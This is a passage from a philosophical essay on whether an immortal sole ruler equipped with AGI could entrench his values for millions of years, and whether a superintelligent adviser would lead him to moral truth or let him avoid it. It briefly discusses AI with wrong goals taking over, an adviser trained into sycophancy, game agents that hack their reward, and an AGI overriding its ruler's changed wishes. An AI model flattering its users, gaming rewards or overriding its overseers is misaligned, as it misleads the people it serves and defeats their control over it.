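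Tivy also appeals to mathematics. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself, and researchers spent years looking for an AI design with provably stable values and didn't find one. He calls this suggestive, which seems about right. But a ruler needs only a very high probability that his institution will stay loyal, not a proof, and he can get that from testing and redundancy if they work as well as Finnveden and his co-authors hope.

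Tivy's best argument is that anyone who succeeds in changing the world undermines the assumptions behind his own values. Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, he says, and its success has made the idea ambiguous. A fresh copy of the 1950s Stalin can't say who now belongs to the working class until somebody has explained the modern world to him. If different explanations lead different copies to different answers, there may be no fact about what Stalin wanted, and so nothing definite for the institution to preserve. The institution then has to pick an answer more or less arbitrarily, or stop the world from changing so that such questions don't arise.

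### Millions of years, and perhaps trillions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim in the Forethought paper that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without developing at all. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They worry most about the AI's loyalty. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every possible source of drift.

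These claims are about what would be feasible. The three authors accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change.

The argument assumes AGI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It also assumes that people learn to give such an AGI the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. The paper treats this problem as likely to be solvable with enough time, since a dominant power would need only human-level AI and an approximate match to its own values. If people build powerful AI without solving it, the paper predicts that AI with the wrong goals will probably rule the world, in which case there would be no human sole ruler. The argument also assumes that the institution starts out dominant and tries to stay so. The thought experiment already makes the ruler dominant, and his ability to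 carry out any feasible plan arguably covers the rest.

Natural disasters would be a fairly minor threat. The worst would throw up enough dust to block sunlight for a few years, and machines with another source of energy could wait for it to clear. The expanding Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, so the institution has to be able to leave before then, and a ruler who halted technology too early would doom his own regime. The institution would also need enough surveillance to stop rebels from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into unoccupied space.

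Aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise stable regime, because they might be just as powerful as the regime when the two met. Finnveden and his co-authors think that meeting is probably billions of years away. Hanson estimates roughly one billion years, and so concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". He may be right that such a reign wouldn't be forever, but it would still last about 200,000 times as long as recorded history. The other limits are physical, since usable energy will eventually run out. Physics may also surprise us, because we have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years.

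### Subjects who approve

Past tyrants tried to remake their subjects by force. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that only a small fraction of their brutality was needed to keep them in power. Most of the brutality was meant to turn normal people, with their selfish concerns, into willing servants.

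A ruler who could design minds would get willing servants without the brutality. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, with preferences chosen by their makers, and he thinks people will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. He points out that a dictator who had designed his subjects to endorse him would know for certain that they would never rebel, so he wouldn't need to watch them. In the Forethought essay, he contrasts this with the dreadful dictatorship people often imagine, something like *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which many people secretly dislike the regime.

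Designed subjects would make Tivy's factions less likely, since a faction needs members who want something the ruler doesn't. But a ruler may care how he gets his support. If he wants his subjects to form their own opinions, or just wants admiration he hasn't arranged, he has to accept some risk that they will turn against him.

Stalin would also have to decide whether his subjects should be loyal to him or to his programme of 1950. Subjects loyal to him would still follow him if his opinions changed, while those loyal to the programme would stop supporting him if he abandoned it.

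### The man or his aims

The same choice arises for the AGI that enforces the ruler's wishes. Suppose that after five hundred years Stalin decides collective farming was a mistake and wants to give the land back to the peasants. An AGI that obeys the living Stalin will give it back, but one that obeys the stored Stalin of 1950 will treat his change of mind as drift and stop him. The first AGI keeps him in power but lets his old aims disappear, while the second preserves those aims by taking control away from him, and would preserve them just as well if he were dead.

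The Forethought paper by Finnveden and others notes that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. A sole ruler stays in control by definition, so his institution has to be stable against everything except his decisions. Its protections therefore do nothing to stop his own mind from changing. MacAskill cares much less about whether a particular person or regime lasts than about whether values last. On his view, a Stalin who lived forever but became kind would matter less than machines carrying out a dead Stalin's orders for a million years.

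A ruler could try to keep both his power and his aims by editing himself. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose exactly what they believe and want, most easily if they are digital. A religious zealot could give himself a faith that no evidence could shake, and a party loyalist could make his loyalty irrevocable. Someone could also make himself want to obey a certain teacher and want to keep that desire, so that he would never have a motive to undo the change. A ruler might use the same technique to avoid finding out that he is wrong. If Stalin edited himself in this way in 1950, he and the stored original would be less likely to disagree. But even with an unshakeable loyalty to the working class, he would still have to decide who belongs to it once robots do all the work.

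### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler doesn't need all of these technologies on the day he takes power. He might be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity* in the Forethought essay.

A ruler's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether his risk of losing power shrinks over time. Suppose a hypothetical ruler has a constant 1 percent chance of losing power each year. His chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. Suppose another ruler has a 10 percent chance of losing power in his first stage, which lasts ten years, and that the risk halves at each later stage. The two rulers are almost equally secure for the first ten years, but the second ruler's chance of surviving every stage is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which never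 falls below about 81 percent, however many stages there are.

Longer stages are not enough by themselves. If each stage lasted twice as long as the one before but always carried a 10 percent risk, the ruler would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving seventeen stages, or 1.3 million years, and the chance would keep falling towards zero. To have any chance of ruling forever, he needs the risks of all the stages to add up to a finite total. That condition is very hard to meet, because a single danger that he can't keep reducing, such as a fixed chance per million years of meeting hostile aliens, would eventually end his rule. Ruling for only a few million years would be much easier.

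Building up security gradually is also easier than doing it all at once, because a ruler can spread the cost over centuries and improve the technology as he goes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that he can secure his power first and then take hundreds of years to decide what he wants to make permanent.

Many rulers have wanted this kind of permanence. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, and gave his buildings names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death the old religion came back and people demolished many of the monuments. MacAskill thinks a ruler who has entrenched himself for a short time will usually see a reason to continue a little longer, because power helps him protect whatever he values. An immortal ruler also has a selfish reason to keep power.

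But a ruler who can't lose power can still give it up, or spend a few centuries reconsidering what he wants, and the calculations above leave this out. If he had a one in a thousand chance each year of deciding to step down, he would almost certainly do so within ten thousand years. However, he might become less likely to step down the longer he ruled, and he could edit himself so that he never would. Even if he did step down, the future would stay open permanently only if whoever took over could prevent another dictatorship. Finnveden and his co-authors point out in the Forethought paper that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will eventually enter one.

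## A dictator with a superintelligent adviser: would he learn what is good and act on it?

A ruler who can't lose power can still change his mind, and a superintelligent adviser could give him better reasons to do so than anyone has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) that some people who expect this to end well don't believe in objective moral truths. They argue in *Convergence and Compromise*, their essay for Forethought, that most people with power probably wouldn't find out what is good and pursue it, even under reasonably good conditions.

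### The case for hope

Many moral disagreements come from mistakes that a good adviser could correct. If the ruler bans a vaccine because he believes it makes children infertile, his adviser can show him that it doesn't. If he says that all suffering matters equally but has never considered fish, his adviser can point out the inconsistency. If false beliefs and inconsistencies cause most moral disagreement, then people who stop making these mistakes should end up with much the same view, whoever they are.

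The remaining questions may be hard only for humans. The Forethought essay quotes Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. A superintelligence might do ethics far better. It could also run billions of simulations for the ruler, each showing what he would think after millions of years of reflection from a different starting point. Since he never dies, he would have time to go through the reasoning himself.

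People have also improved their moral views without any such help. Huemer (2016) points out in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer attributes part of this decline to a change in values, since men of the past saw many more things as reasons to kill. He thinks people have become more liberal because they have slowly recognised that liberalism is objectively correct. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. An immortal with a superintelligent adviser might make much more moral progress, given that people got this far with short lives and ordinary brains.

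A narrow target can still be hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. The ruler might not even need to start out wanting to do good *de dicto*. According to a note to the Forethought essay, people could acquire that desire while reflecting, on strong forms of realism. He would also be so rich that he could do good while giving up little he cared about, and he would have to convince only himself, whereas a society has to get many people to agree.

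A contributor to the online exchange *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* bases a similar hope on human nature, arguing that human brains are very alike and that people have already converged a lot on morality. The exchange includes the claim that "it shouldn't matter who does the job", because good reflection should lead to the same place wherever it starts. But the exchange contrasts such reflection with making one person dictator for life, so the claim applies better to a ruler who hands the decision over to an open-ended inquiry than to one who consults his adviser and then pleases himself.

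### Agreement so far

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the Forethought essay that this agreement reveals little about what people ultimately value, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support building hospitals. But with enough technology, the first might turn everyone into uniformly blissful beings who hardly want anything, and the second might regard that as a disaster.

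Some agreement also comes from pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the Church's president had a revelation that Mormons should give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on a sole ruler. He would be free of one bad influence on his judgement, but if other people agreed because of pressure, we have no reason to expect him to agree with them.

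People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse model this as Brownian motion, a path made of many tiny random steps. The average distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so ten thousand times as much reflection would leave them a hundred times as far apart. The model has two dimensions. When a commenter on their summary objected that nothing justified this number, Moorhouse agreed that it was arbitrary and said that views would diverge faster with more dimensions.

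A more serious problem is that the walkers in the model have no destination. If they all tended to drift back towards the same point, they would end up scattered around it, and the average distance between them would stop growing. Someone who thinks good arguments pull people towards the truth will therefore reject the model, since it describes what reflection would be like without that pull.

### Progress so far

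Moral progress is weak evidence too, because we judge it by our own values. The Forethought essay borrows an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a person on a beach at sunset feels lucky that the line of light on the water points straight at them, though everyone else on the beach sees it pointing at them too. Similarly, if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now see a long move away from individualism as moral progress.

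The record is mixed even by a fixed standard. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might regret that families have become so much smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. The essay also cites a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't vetted. It found that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the past forty years on matters like divorce and homosexuality.

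Much past progress happened because mistreated people organised, protested and went on strike. Chickens, people who don't yet exist, and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude can't do that. A sole ruler could also ignore every strike and protest by those who can, which is a serious objection to expecting progress from him. He would have to notice by himself, or let his adviser tell him, what earlier rulers learned from angry crowds.

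Huemer's explanation of the trend has also drawn criticism. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but says we need to know why, since skilled speakers win people over with bad arguments and minorities adopt the views of whoever controls the schools and courts. He cites a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, in which people watched a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. Their estimates differed widely at first but converged once they had to describe the movement to the group. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits better with there being no mind-independent moral truths.

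Even if Huemer is right, liberalism as he defines it leaves most ethical questions open. He says that nearly every ethicist today is a liberal, but ethicists still disagree about what makes a life go well, how much animals matter and whether it is good to create more happy people. A ruler could accept every liberal principle and still fall far short of creating a mostly-great future. He might also conclude that someone who believes in moral equality shouldn't rule everyone else, and that would make him much better than most dictators.

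### The main argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a more general argument, which the Forethought essay states for society as a whole. Applied to a sole ruler, it goes roughly like this:

1. The ruler will bring about a mostly-great future only if he reaches the right moral view, or one very close to it, and acts on it.
2. If moral realism is true, the right view is probably strange, even alien, and far from what he already wants.
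3. If externalism is also true, he can believe this view and remain unmoved.
4. If internalism is true and externalism false, believing the view would push him to act against his own interests, so he has a motive not to find out.
5. So if realism is true, he probably won't act on the right view.
6. If subjectivism is true, the right view for whoever is asking is the one they would reach by their own preferred way of reflecting. The ruler will reach the same view only if he makes the same choices as they would at many points where no fact settles the matter.
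7. He probably won't make the same choices.
8. So on either theory, he probably won't bring about a mostly-great future.

Premise 1 depends on the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures is very good. Someone who finds talk of realism confusing can restate the rest of the argument by asking whether aliens and AIs would reach the same moral view as humans after enough thought, or whether only beings who started out alike would agree.

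### If there is a truth to find

MacAskill and Moorhouse give little direct support for premise 2. They reason that if moral truth doesn't depend on what people want, a match between the two would be surprising. But some realists expect the truth to look fairly familiar. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism agree about which acts are right and wrong. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, lays out the reasoning. Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will. Parfit claims that everyone has strong enough reasons to want what is best from an impartial point of view, so these are the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Consequentialists would choose the same principles. They are also very likely the only principles nobody could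 reasonably reject, which is the contractualist test.

Critics from all three traditions complained that Parfit had misrepresented their theory. Baumann grants that the theories agree on principles but objects that they still give incompatible explanations of why an act is wrong. A ruler might not care about that, since he only has to decide what to do. But the agreed principles are the ones that make things go best, so a ruler deciding how to fill a galaxy needs to know which outcomes are best, and Parfit's argument doesn't settle that.

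Agreement about what is good would also leave open whether the ruler is motivated to act on it. Parfit's central complaint in *Normativity* (2006) is that philosophers confuse the force of a reason with its power to move anyone. A reason to spare the chickens would be just as good if it didn't move the ruler at all. Michael Smith is more hopeful in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Because moral argument tends to bring people to agreement, he expects fully rational people to converge in what they *want* as well as in what they believe. If he is right, a fully rational ruler would need no further motivation. But Smith's evidence comes from arguments between people who had to live with one another, and the ruler may be far from fully rational when he decides whether to listen.

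Premises 3 and 4 establish less than they seem to. If externalism is true, the ruler might not care about what is good, but he still could, and many people act on their moral beliefs even when they lose something by it. Internalism varies in strength. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that many internalists think moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override it.

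Even if the strongest internalism is true, the ruler might not act on what his adviser teaches him. Dung describes strong internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how moral knowledge will affect people. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. A strong internalist says that she isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, but doesn't deny that such people exist. The ruler could be like her. He could master everything he was taught, repeat it fluently and carry on as before, and philosophers would disagree about whether to call this "belief". He might also have less reason to avoid the lesson than premise 4 suggests, because it could leave his motives unchanged.

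Philosophers cannot rule out any of these possibilities. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were almost evenly split on motivation, with 41 percent favouring internalism and 45 percent externalism.

The realist half of the argument shows that the ruler could easily fail, not that he probably would. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude only that we shouldn't be confident people will act on correct moral beliefs, and they consider agreement more likely if realism is true.

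### Does learning make anyone good?

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason to expect knowledge and concern to develop together. In an abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he suggests treating moral thinking as part of thinking in general. Foraging animals use general learning to model their surroundings, including what to expect will be good or bad for them as well as where things are. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he asks whether artificial systems could reliably detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He draws on evidence that psychopaths also have other cognitive deficits. If moral learning and general learning depend on each other, it might be hard to build a highly intelligent system that was blind to ethics.

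Dung replies that an agent can understand morality without caring about it. He defends what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An AI that wants only to make paperclips could be the world's best moral philosopher and still have no reason, given its goal, to want anything else, because changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. As Dung acknowledges, Railton claims only that moral ability might normally come with a superintelligence's other abilities, not that a superintelligence must be moral.

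Dung has the stronger argument about AI, and he supports it with examples of systems that learn to collect points in a video game by going round in circles. But the ruler is human, and people do reconsider their deepest aims. Dung allows that intelligence and goals might be independent in machines but not in humans, so Railton's idea is more promising for the ruler than for the adviser. Unfortunately, the adviser does the learning. A child who grows up among other people may come to care about them while finding out how they feel, and a ruler skips that process if he reads a perfect summary of their feelings instead.

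### Two utilitarians

The subjectivist half of the argument is stronger. People's present preferences conflict, if only because each person especially wants not to starve himself, so a subjectivist who hopes for agreement has to look to what people would prefer after ideal reflection. He then has to explain what makes a way of reflecting ideal. If one method is objectively correct, he is relying on the kind of objective standard that subjectivists distrusted. If each person uses the method he prefers, people may end up with different preferences without anyone having made a mistake.

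The Forethought essay gives the example of two people who agree on far more than most people do. Both have become classical utilitarians, so they want as much happiness as possible and nothing else. Even if they also agree that a computer running the right program could be happy, they still have to decide which experiences are best. There may be vast numbers of possible experiences that nobody has had yet, including some that a person couldn't have without ceasing to be the same person.

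Either of the two utilitarians, here called Maya and Tom, might become sole ruler. Maya thinks the best experience is calm, unbroken bliss, while Tom thinks it is something like the thrill of solving a hard problem. Each would fill the galaxies with minds designed for the favoured experience. If Maya thinks Tom would produce only a tenth as much happiness as she would with the same energy, then his best possible universe scores 0.1 by her standard, and a mostly-great future needs 0.5. Tom may think the same about hers. The figures are invented, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their companion essay that the great majority of experiences are probably less than half as good as the very best, for the resources they use.

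A realist can say that Maya or Tom is wrong even after both have corrected their factual errors, but a subjectivist can't. Measuring pleasure doesn't help, because pleasures seem to have little in common. Parfit's list, quoted in a note to the Forethought essay, includes satisfying an intense thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. Measuring how strongly a mind is drawn towards an experience also has problems, because people value sad films and gruelling exercise, and someone may crave an experience without thinking it worth having.

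MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open choices *free parameters*, and there are many more outside utilitarianism, such as whether anything besides wellbeing matters, like beauty or wild nature, and whether the millionth happy life adds as much as the first. Reflection also has free parameters. When an intuition conflicts with a simple theory, some people give up the intuition and others give up the theory. People also differ in how far they will let an argument take them from their original values.

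A high rate of agreement on each question may not be enough. If two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have about a 35 percent chance of agreeing on all ten. With fifty questions, the chance is about half a percent. These figures exaggerate the problem because real questions aren't independent, and people who share a temperament or an upbringing will tend to agree on many of them together. Some disagreements would also matter very little. But if a single wrong answer can lose most of the value, the chance that the ruler shares all of somebody's important answers could be small even if he came from the same town.

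MacAskill and Moorhouse give the same reply to the hope that people would converge because their brains are similar. They compare this hope to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They think either hardly anybody would converge, or a wide range of humans, aliens and AIs would, because something about the world, such as the quality of experiences or the strength of the arguments, led them all to the same view. They find it less plausible that humans would all agree with one another and with nobody else.

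Two kinds of subjectivist can be more relaxed about who rules. One mainly wants friends and family to live well and nothing appalling to happen elsewhere, which many different rulers could satisfy. The other expects that people who reflect will come to want others to get what they want. A ruler who came to want this would leave Maya some galaxies even if he didn't share her opinion of bliss. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that reflection would probably change both people beyond recognition, and they compare counting on such goodwill to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever. That is a good reason not to be confident, but wanting other people to get what they want is much easier to agree on than the ideal experience, so it may be the most likely way for a reflective ruler to please people who disagree with him.

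### Is it a fetish to want to do what is right?

If the right view is far from what the ruler already wants, he will have no reason to look for it unless he has some wish to do good *de dicto*, meaning a wish to do whatever is good. Smith thinks there is something wrong with people who are moved mainly by such a wish. In *The Moral Problem* he considers someone who loses an argument about politics and, as a good person would, becomes motivated to vote for a different party. An externalist has to explain why her motives changed along with her opinion, and the obvious explanation is that she wanted all along to do whatever was right. Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. If they cared about these things only because they were right, their concern for morality would be a fetish. Bernard Williams had earlier made a similar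 complaint about a man who can't rescue his own wife without first reflecting that morality permits it.

Hallvard Lillehammer replied in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (1997) that there is often nothing wrong with this motive, and that it can be admirable when direct concern fails. For example, a man worn out from nursing his father may no longer feel any tenderness but stay another night because he believes he should, and we would hardly call his motive a fetish.

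The ruler is often in this man's position. He can't feel direct concern for trillions of people he will never meet, and he may feel none at all for a kind of mind that nobody has built yet. Smith's objection also seems aimed at people who care about *nothing but* doing right. A ruler could love his children for their own sake and also want to know whether he is making a terrible mistake about everyone else's. That second desire might only start the inquiry, and he could then come to care directly about what he found.

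### What the adviser knows and what the ruler does

Even if a moral truth exists and the adviser is clever enough to find it, the adviser may not have learned how. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse said that skills are much easier to train when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers, and that moral reasoning has few. An AI might learn something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. Another participant worried that the first human-level AIs might give "sycophantic" advice, and only "when humans think to ask for it". A ruler who rewarded his adviser for pleasing answers could make it sycophantic without meaning to.

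If the adviser does know what is good, the ruler still has to ask. He may ask a narrower question and get an excellent answer to it. A devout ruler might ask what his religion implies about digital minds, assuming the religion is true. An environmentalist might forbid any line of thought that ended with fewer forests. The Forethought essay calls this constrained reflection, and however long it continues, it can't correct the beliefs it takes for granted.

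If the ruler asks the open question, he may not believe the answer. An argument that would convince him after a million years of study may not convince him now. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Immortality does help here, since the ruler could spend centuries learning what he needed to follow the argument. But he would have to want to, and to accept that it might make him a very different person.

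If he believes the answer, he may still put off acting on it. He could decide, for example, to finish building a palace before he reforms the treatment of digital minds. Because he has no natural lifespan, he might never feel that he is running out of time.

The dictator could avoid most of these difficulties by ordering the adviser once to work out what is best and do it, whether or not he finds the result convincing. This would take one moment of sincere moral concern rather than a lifetime of it, and is probably the best hope for a decent but lazy ruler. But he would have to trust the adviser completely, and he could still cancel the order once it meant giving up something he loved.

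### Five to ten percent

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if civilisation survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. According to the Forethought essay, its arguments first moved him to nearly 10 percent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent.

This figure is an average over everything that might happen if civilisation survives, not the chance of any particular outcome. A 5 percent chance of a perfect future and a 95 percent chance of a worthless one would give 5 percent, as would a guaranteed future one-twentieth as good as the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse largely set aside "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, when they state the figure in their summary.

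It is also not an estimate of how well a sole ruler would do. Most of MacAskill's optimism comes from a different possibility, in which a minority of people find the right view and bargain with everyone else. He and Moorhouse list concentration of power among the main obstacles to that, so they presumably think a dictatorship would do worse than the average, but they don't give a number.

Their argument doesn't provide one either. They argue only that *most* people wouldn't find the right view and act on it. That would be true even if 30 percent of people would, in which case a ruler picked at random would have a 30 percent chance of doing so. When they discuss bargaining, they consider minorities as small as one person in a million. A random ruler's chances could therefore be anywhere from substantial to negligible, and the people who become dictators are not a random sample.

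One commenter on the summary suggested that although most people never look for moral truth, the few who do could gradually win over the rest across many generations. Moorhouse answered that this works only if the better views are also the more persuasive ones, and that bad ideas may spread more easily. The commenter thought that those few would still have some effect unless truth made an idea *less* likely to spread. Under a sole immortal ruler, they would have to persuade one man, and no new generation would replace him.

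A contributor to the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why we should aim for the best future, a narrow target we will probably miss, instead of steadily improving the society we have. He compared society to a ship in uncharted water, whose crew should make it better at finding good regions rather than head for one small island. A ruler who took this advice would need to recognise when things were getting worse, and to keep some people around him who were free to tell him so, but he wouldn't need to know what the best possible universe looks like.

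## A ruler who avoids learning what is right

Ten million digital minds, designed to enjoy the work, might run the sole ruler's palace. His superintelligent adviser could immediately tell him whether he is wronging them. If he learns that he is, he will have to either free them or keep them knowing that he shouldn't, so he may prefer not to find out. This would be *wilful ignorance*, choosing not to learn something because of what one would then be obliged to do.

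People often avoid learning what is right. In *Convergence and Compromise*, their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, as internalists think, then a persuasive enough lecture will lead the listener to give money away. Most people hear a few such lectures anyway, but nobody can make a sole ruler listen to one.

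### Five ways not to find out

The easiest way for a ruler to avoid learning what is right is never to ask, which doesn't require a decision. The servants seem cheerful, the ruler is busy, and the subject doesn't come up. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people today seldom act as though they were profoundly ignorant about morality. They want more of the things they like, including their own power, and a ruler with the same attitude has no moral doubts to suppress.

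A more thoughtful ruler might ask what is right, but only within fixed assumptions. For example, he might tell the adviser to assume that only biological humans matter, and then ask how a good master should treat digital servants. The adviser reasons very well from that assumption and concludes that he should keep them in good repair. This is constrained reflection, and it lets the ruler say truthfully that he took the best advice available.

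He could also choose agreeable advisers. The Forethought essay expects people to rely on superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities. A ruler might interview a hundred of them and keep the one that seemed most sensible to him, probably one that agreed with him. He could do the same with simulations of his own reflection. Some will approve of the palace as it is, and he can decide that those are the ones that went well.

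If he can't replace an honest adviser, he can order it to soften its answers. It might then tell him that "some questions remain about the servants' welfare", which is true but won't trouble him.

Finally, the ruler can edit himself so that a belief can't change. MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* that people can now alter their own beliefs only clumsily, by changing their friends, what they read or what drugs they take. With a more precise technique, the ruler could make himself certain that digital minds feel nothing. The other four methods can fail by accident, for instance if a servant bursts into tears in front of him. After the edit, he would not take the tears as a sign of feeling. MacAskill worries that ordinary people might also fix their beliefs this way, because their neighbours expect them to show an unshakeable horror of some unpopular view.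 A sole ruler faces no such pressure, so he would need some other reason to edit himself.

### Declining out of love

A ruler's reason for not wanting to learn what is right needn't be a bad one. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, you buy your partner a birthday present and skip the reflection that might have led you not to. Hardly anyone would call this wicked. Many people would think less of you if you did reflect, and even less if you then gave the money to a stranger.

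The ruler may feel the same about his daughter. He suspects that an adviser with enough time could persuade him to see her as one person among trillions, with no special claim on him. He doesn't doubt the adviser's logic, but he doesn't want to become a man who sees her that way, even if that man would be right.

But your present affects other people very little, whereas the ruler's fondness for his family might determine who gets a galaxy. In *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, Kai Spiekermann (2013) defends a modest duty of inquiry, which applies when evidence is easy to get and would help a well-meaning person bring about better outcomes. His example is someone who flies often and enjoys reading about efficient new aeroplanes but never looks up the emissions from his own flights. By that standard, hardly anyone has ever had a stronger duty to ask than a ruler with a superintelligent adviser,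 since he can ask in one sentence and the answer could affect everybody.

### Why free information usually helps

According to a well-known argument, a rational person should never turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in his 1967 paper *On the Principle of Total Evidence*.

Suppose the ruler has to choose an action *a*, and its value to him, *u*(*a*, *s*), depends on some fact *s* that he doesn't know. If he chooses now, the best he can expect is

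max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)],

where E stands for the average weighted by probability. If he looks at some evidence *e* before choosing, he can expect

E over *e* of { max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *e*] }.

For the ruler, looking at the evidence before choosing is on average at least as good as choosing now, because he can always ignore the evidence and do what he would have done anyway. If there is some chance that the evidence would show him a better action, looking is better on average.

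For example, he may be deciding whether to plant a new crop everywhere. He thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will thrive, which he values at 100, and a 40 percent chance that it will ruin the soil, which he values at 0. Keeping the old crop is worth 50. If he has to decide now, he plants the new crop, with an expected value of 60. If he can first run a free and perfectly reliable test, he plants the new crop only if it will thrive and otherwise keeps the old one, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80.

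The proof assumes that the evidence is free, that hearing it doesn't hurt in itself, and that the ruler revises his beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that *u* stays the same, meaning that he wants the same things after looking at the evidence as he did before, but moral reflection can change what he wants.

### When learning changes what he wants

Suppose the ruler values his present plan for the world at 100. If he reflects on it with his adviser, he has a 70 percent chance of finding an improvement that raises its value to 105, and a 30 percent chance of rejecting the plan's whole purpose and carrying out a different plan, which he now values at 10. By his present values, the expected value of reflecting is 0.7 × 105 + 0.3 × 10 = 76.5. He does better to keep his plan without reflecting, even though reflection takes no effort or resources and he expects to make no mistakes.

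Good's argument fails here because the ruler can no longer count on ignoring what he learns. Once converted, he won't want to ignore it. Even a small risk of conversion can be enough reason not to reflect. With these values, the ruler should refuse to reflect if the chance of conversion is above about 5 percent, because he stands to gain 5 and lose 90.

He would accept the original odds only if he valued acting on his changed view at more than about 88, since 0.7 × 105 + 0.3 × 88.3 is about 100. If he wants to do good *de dicto*, meaning whatever is in fact best, he might value it that highly even though the new plan may look dreadful to him now. He would take the fact that careful thought leads to the plan as evidence that he has misjudged it. His aim stays the same and reflection changes only his beliefs about how to achieve it, so Good's theorem applies to him after all.

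Even this ruler might refuse if he distrusted the process of reflection. If he thinks a conversion is equally likely to be an insight worth 150 or a blunder worth 10, he values it at 80, which isn't enough. So he needs some confidence in the process as well as the right motive.

A ruler without that motive can do better than refusing outright if he can accept every improvement to his plan and block every change in its purpose. He can then expect 0.7 × 105 + 0.3 × 100 = 103.5, which is more than he gets from leaving things alone and far more than he gets from open reflection. A clever person who wanted particular things and didn't care whether they were best would therefore choose constrained reflection.

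Ordinary people can't reliably avoid learning what is right, because they don't know beforehand which conversation will change them. Someone might go to a lecture to please a friend and become a vegetarian as a result. A superintelligent adviser could predict such changes, and the ruler could tell it to pass on only what he would be glad to have learned, judged by his current values. A more capable adviser might make him harder to convert, because it would be better at keeping him from hearing arguments that could change those values.

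### Insight or brainwashing?

All these sums require the ruler to put a number on a life with different values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that nobody can do this for some choices. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say that it is marvellous and that no human could understand why, but they are now judging it as vampires. Her everyday example is having a first child. You can only learn what being a parent is like by becoming one, and doing so also changes what you care about. You can't compare the two lives in advance by imagining how each would suit you, because you don't know what one of them is like or what you would care about while living it.

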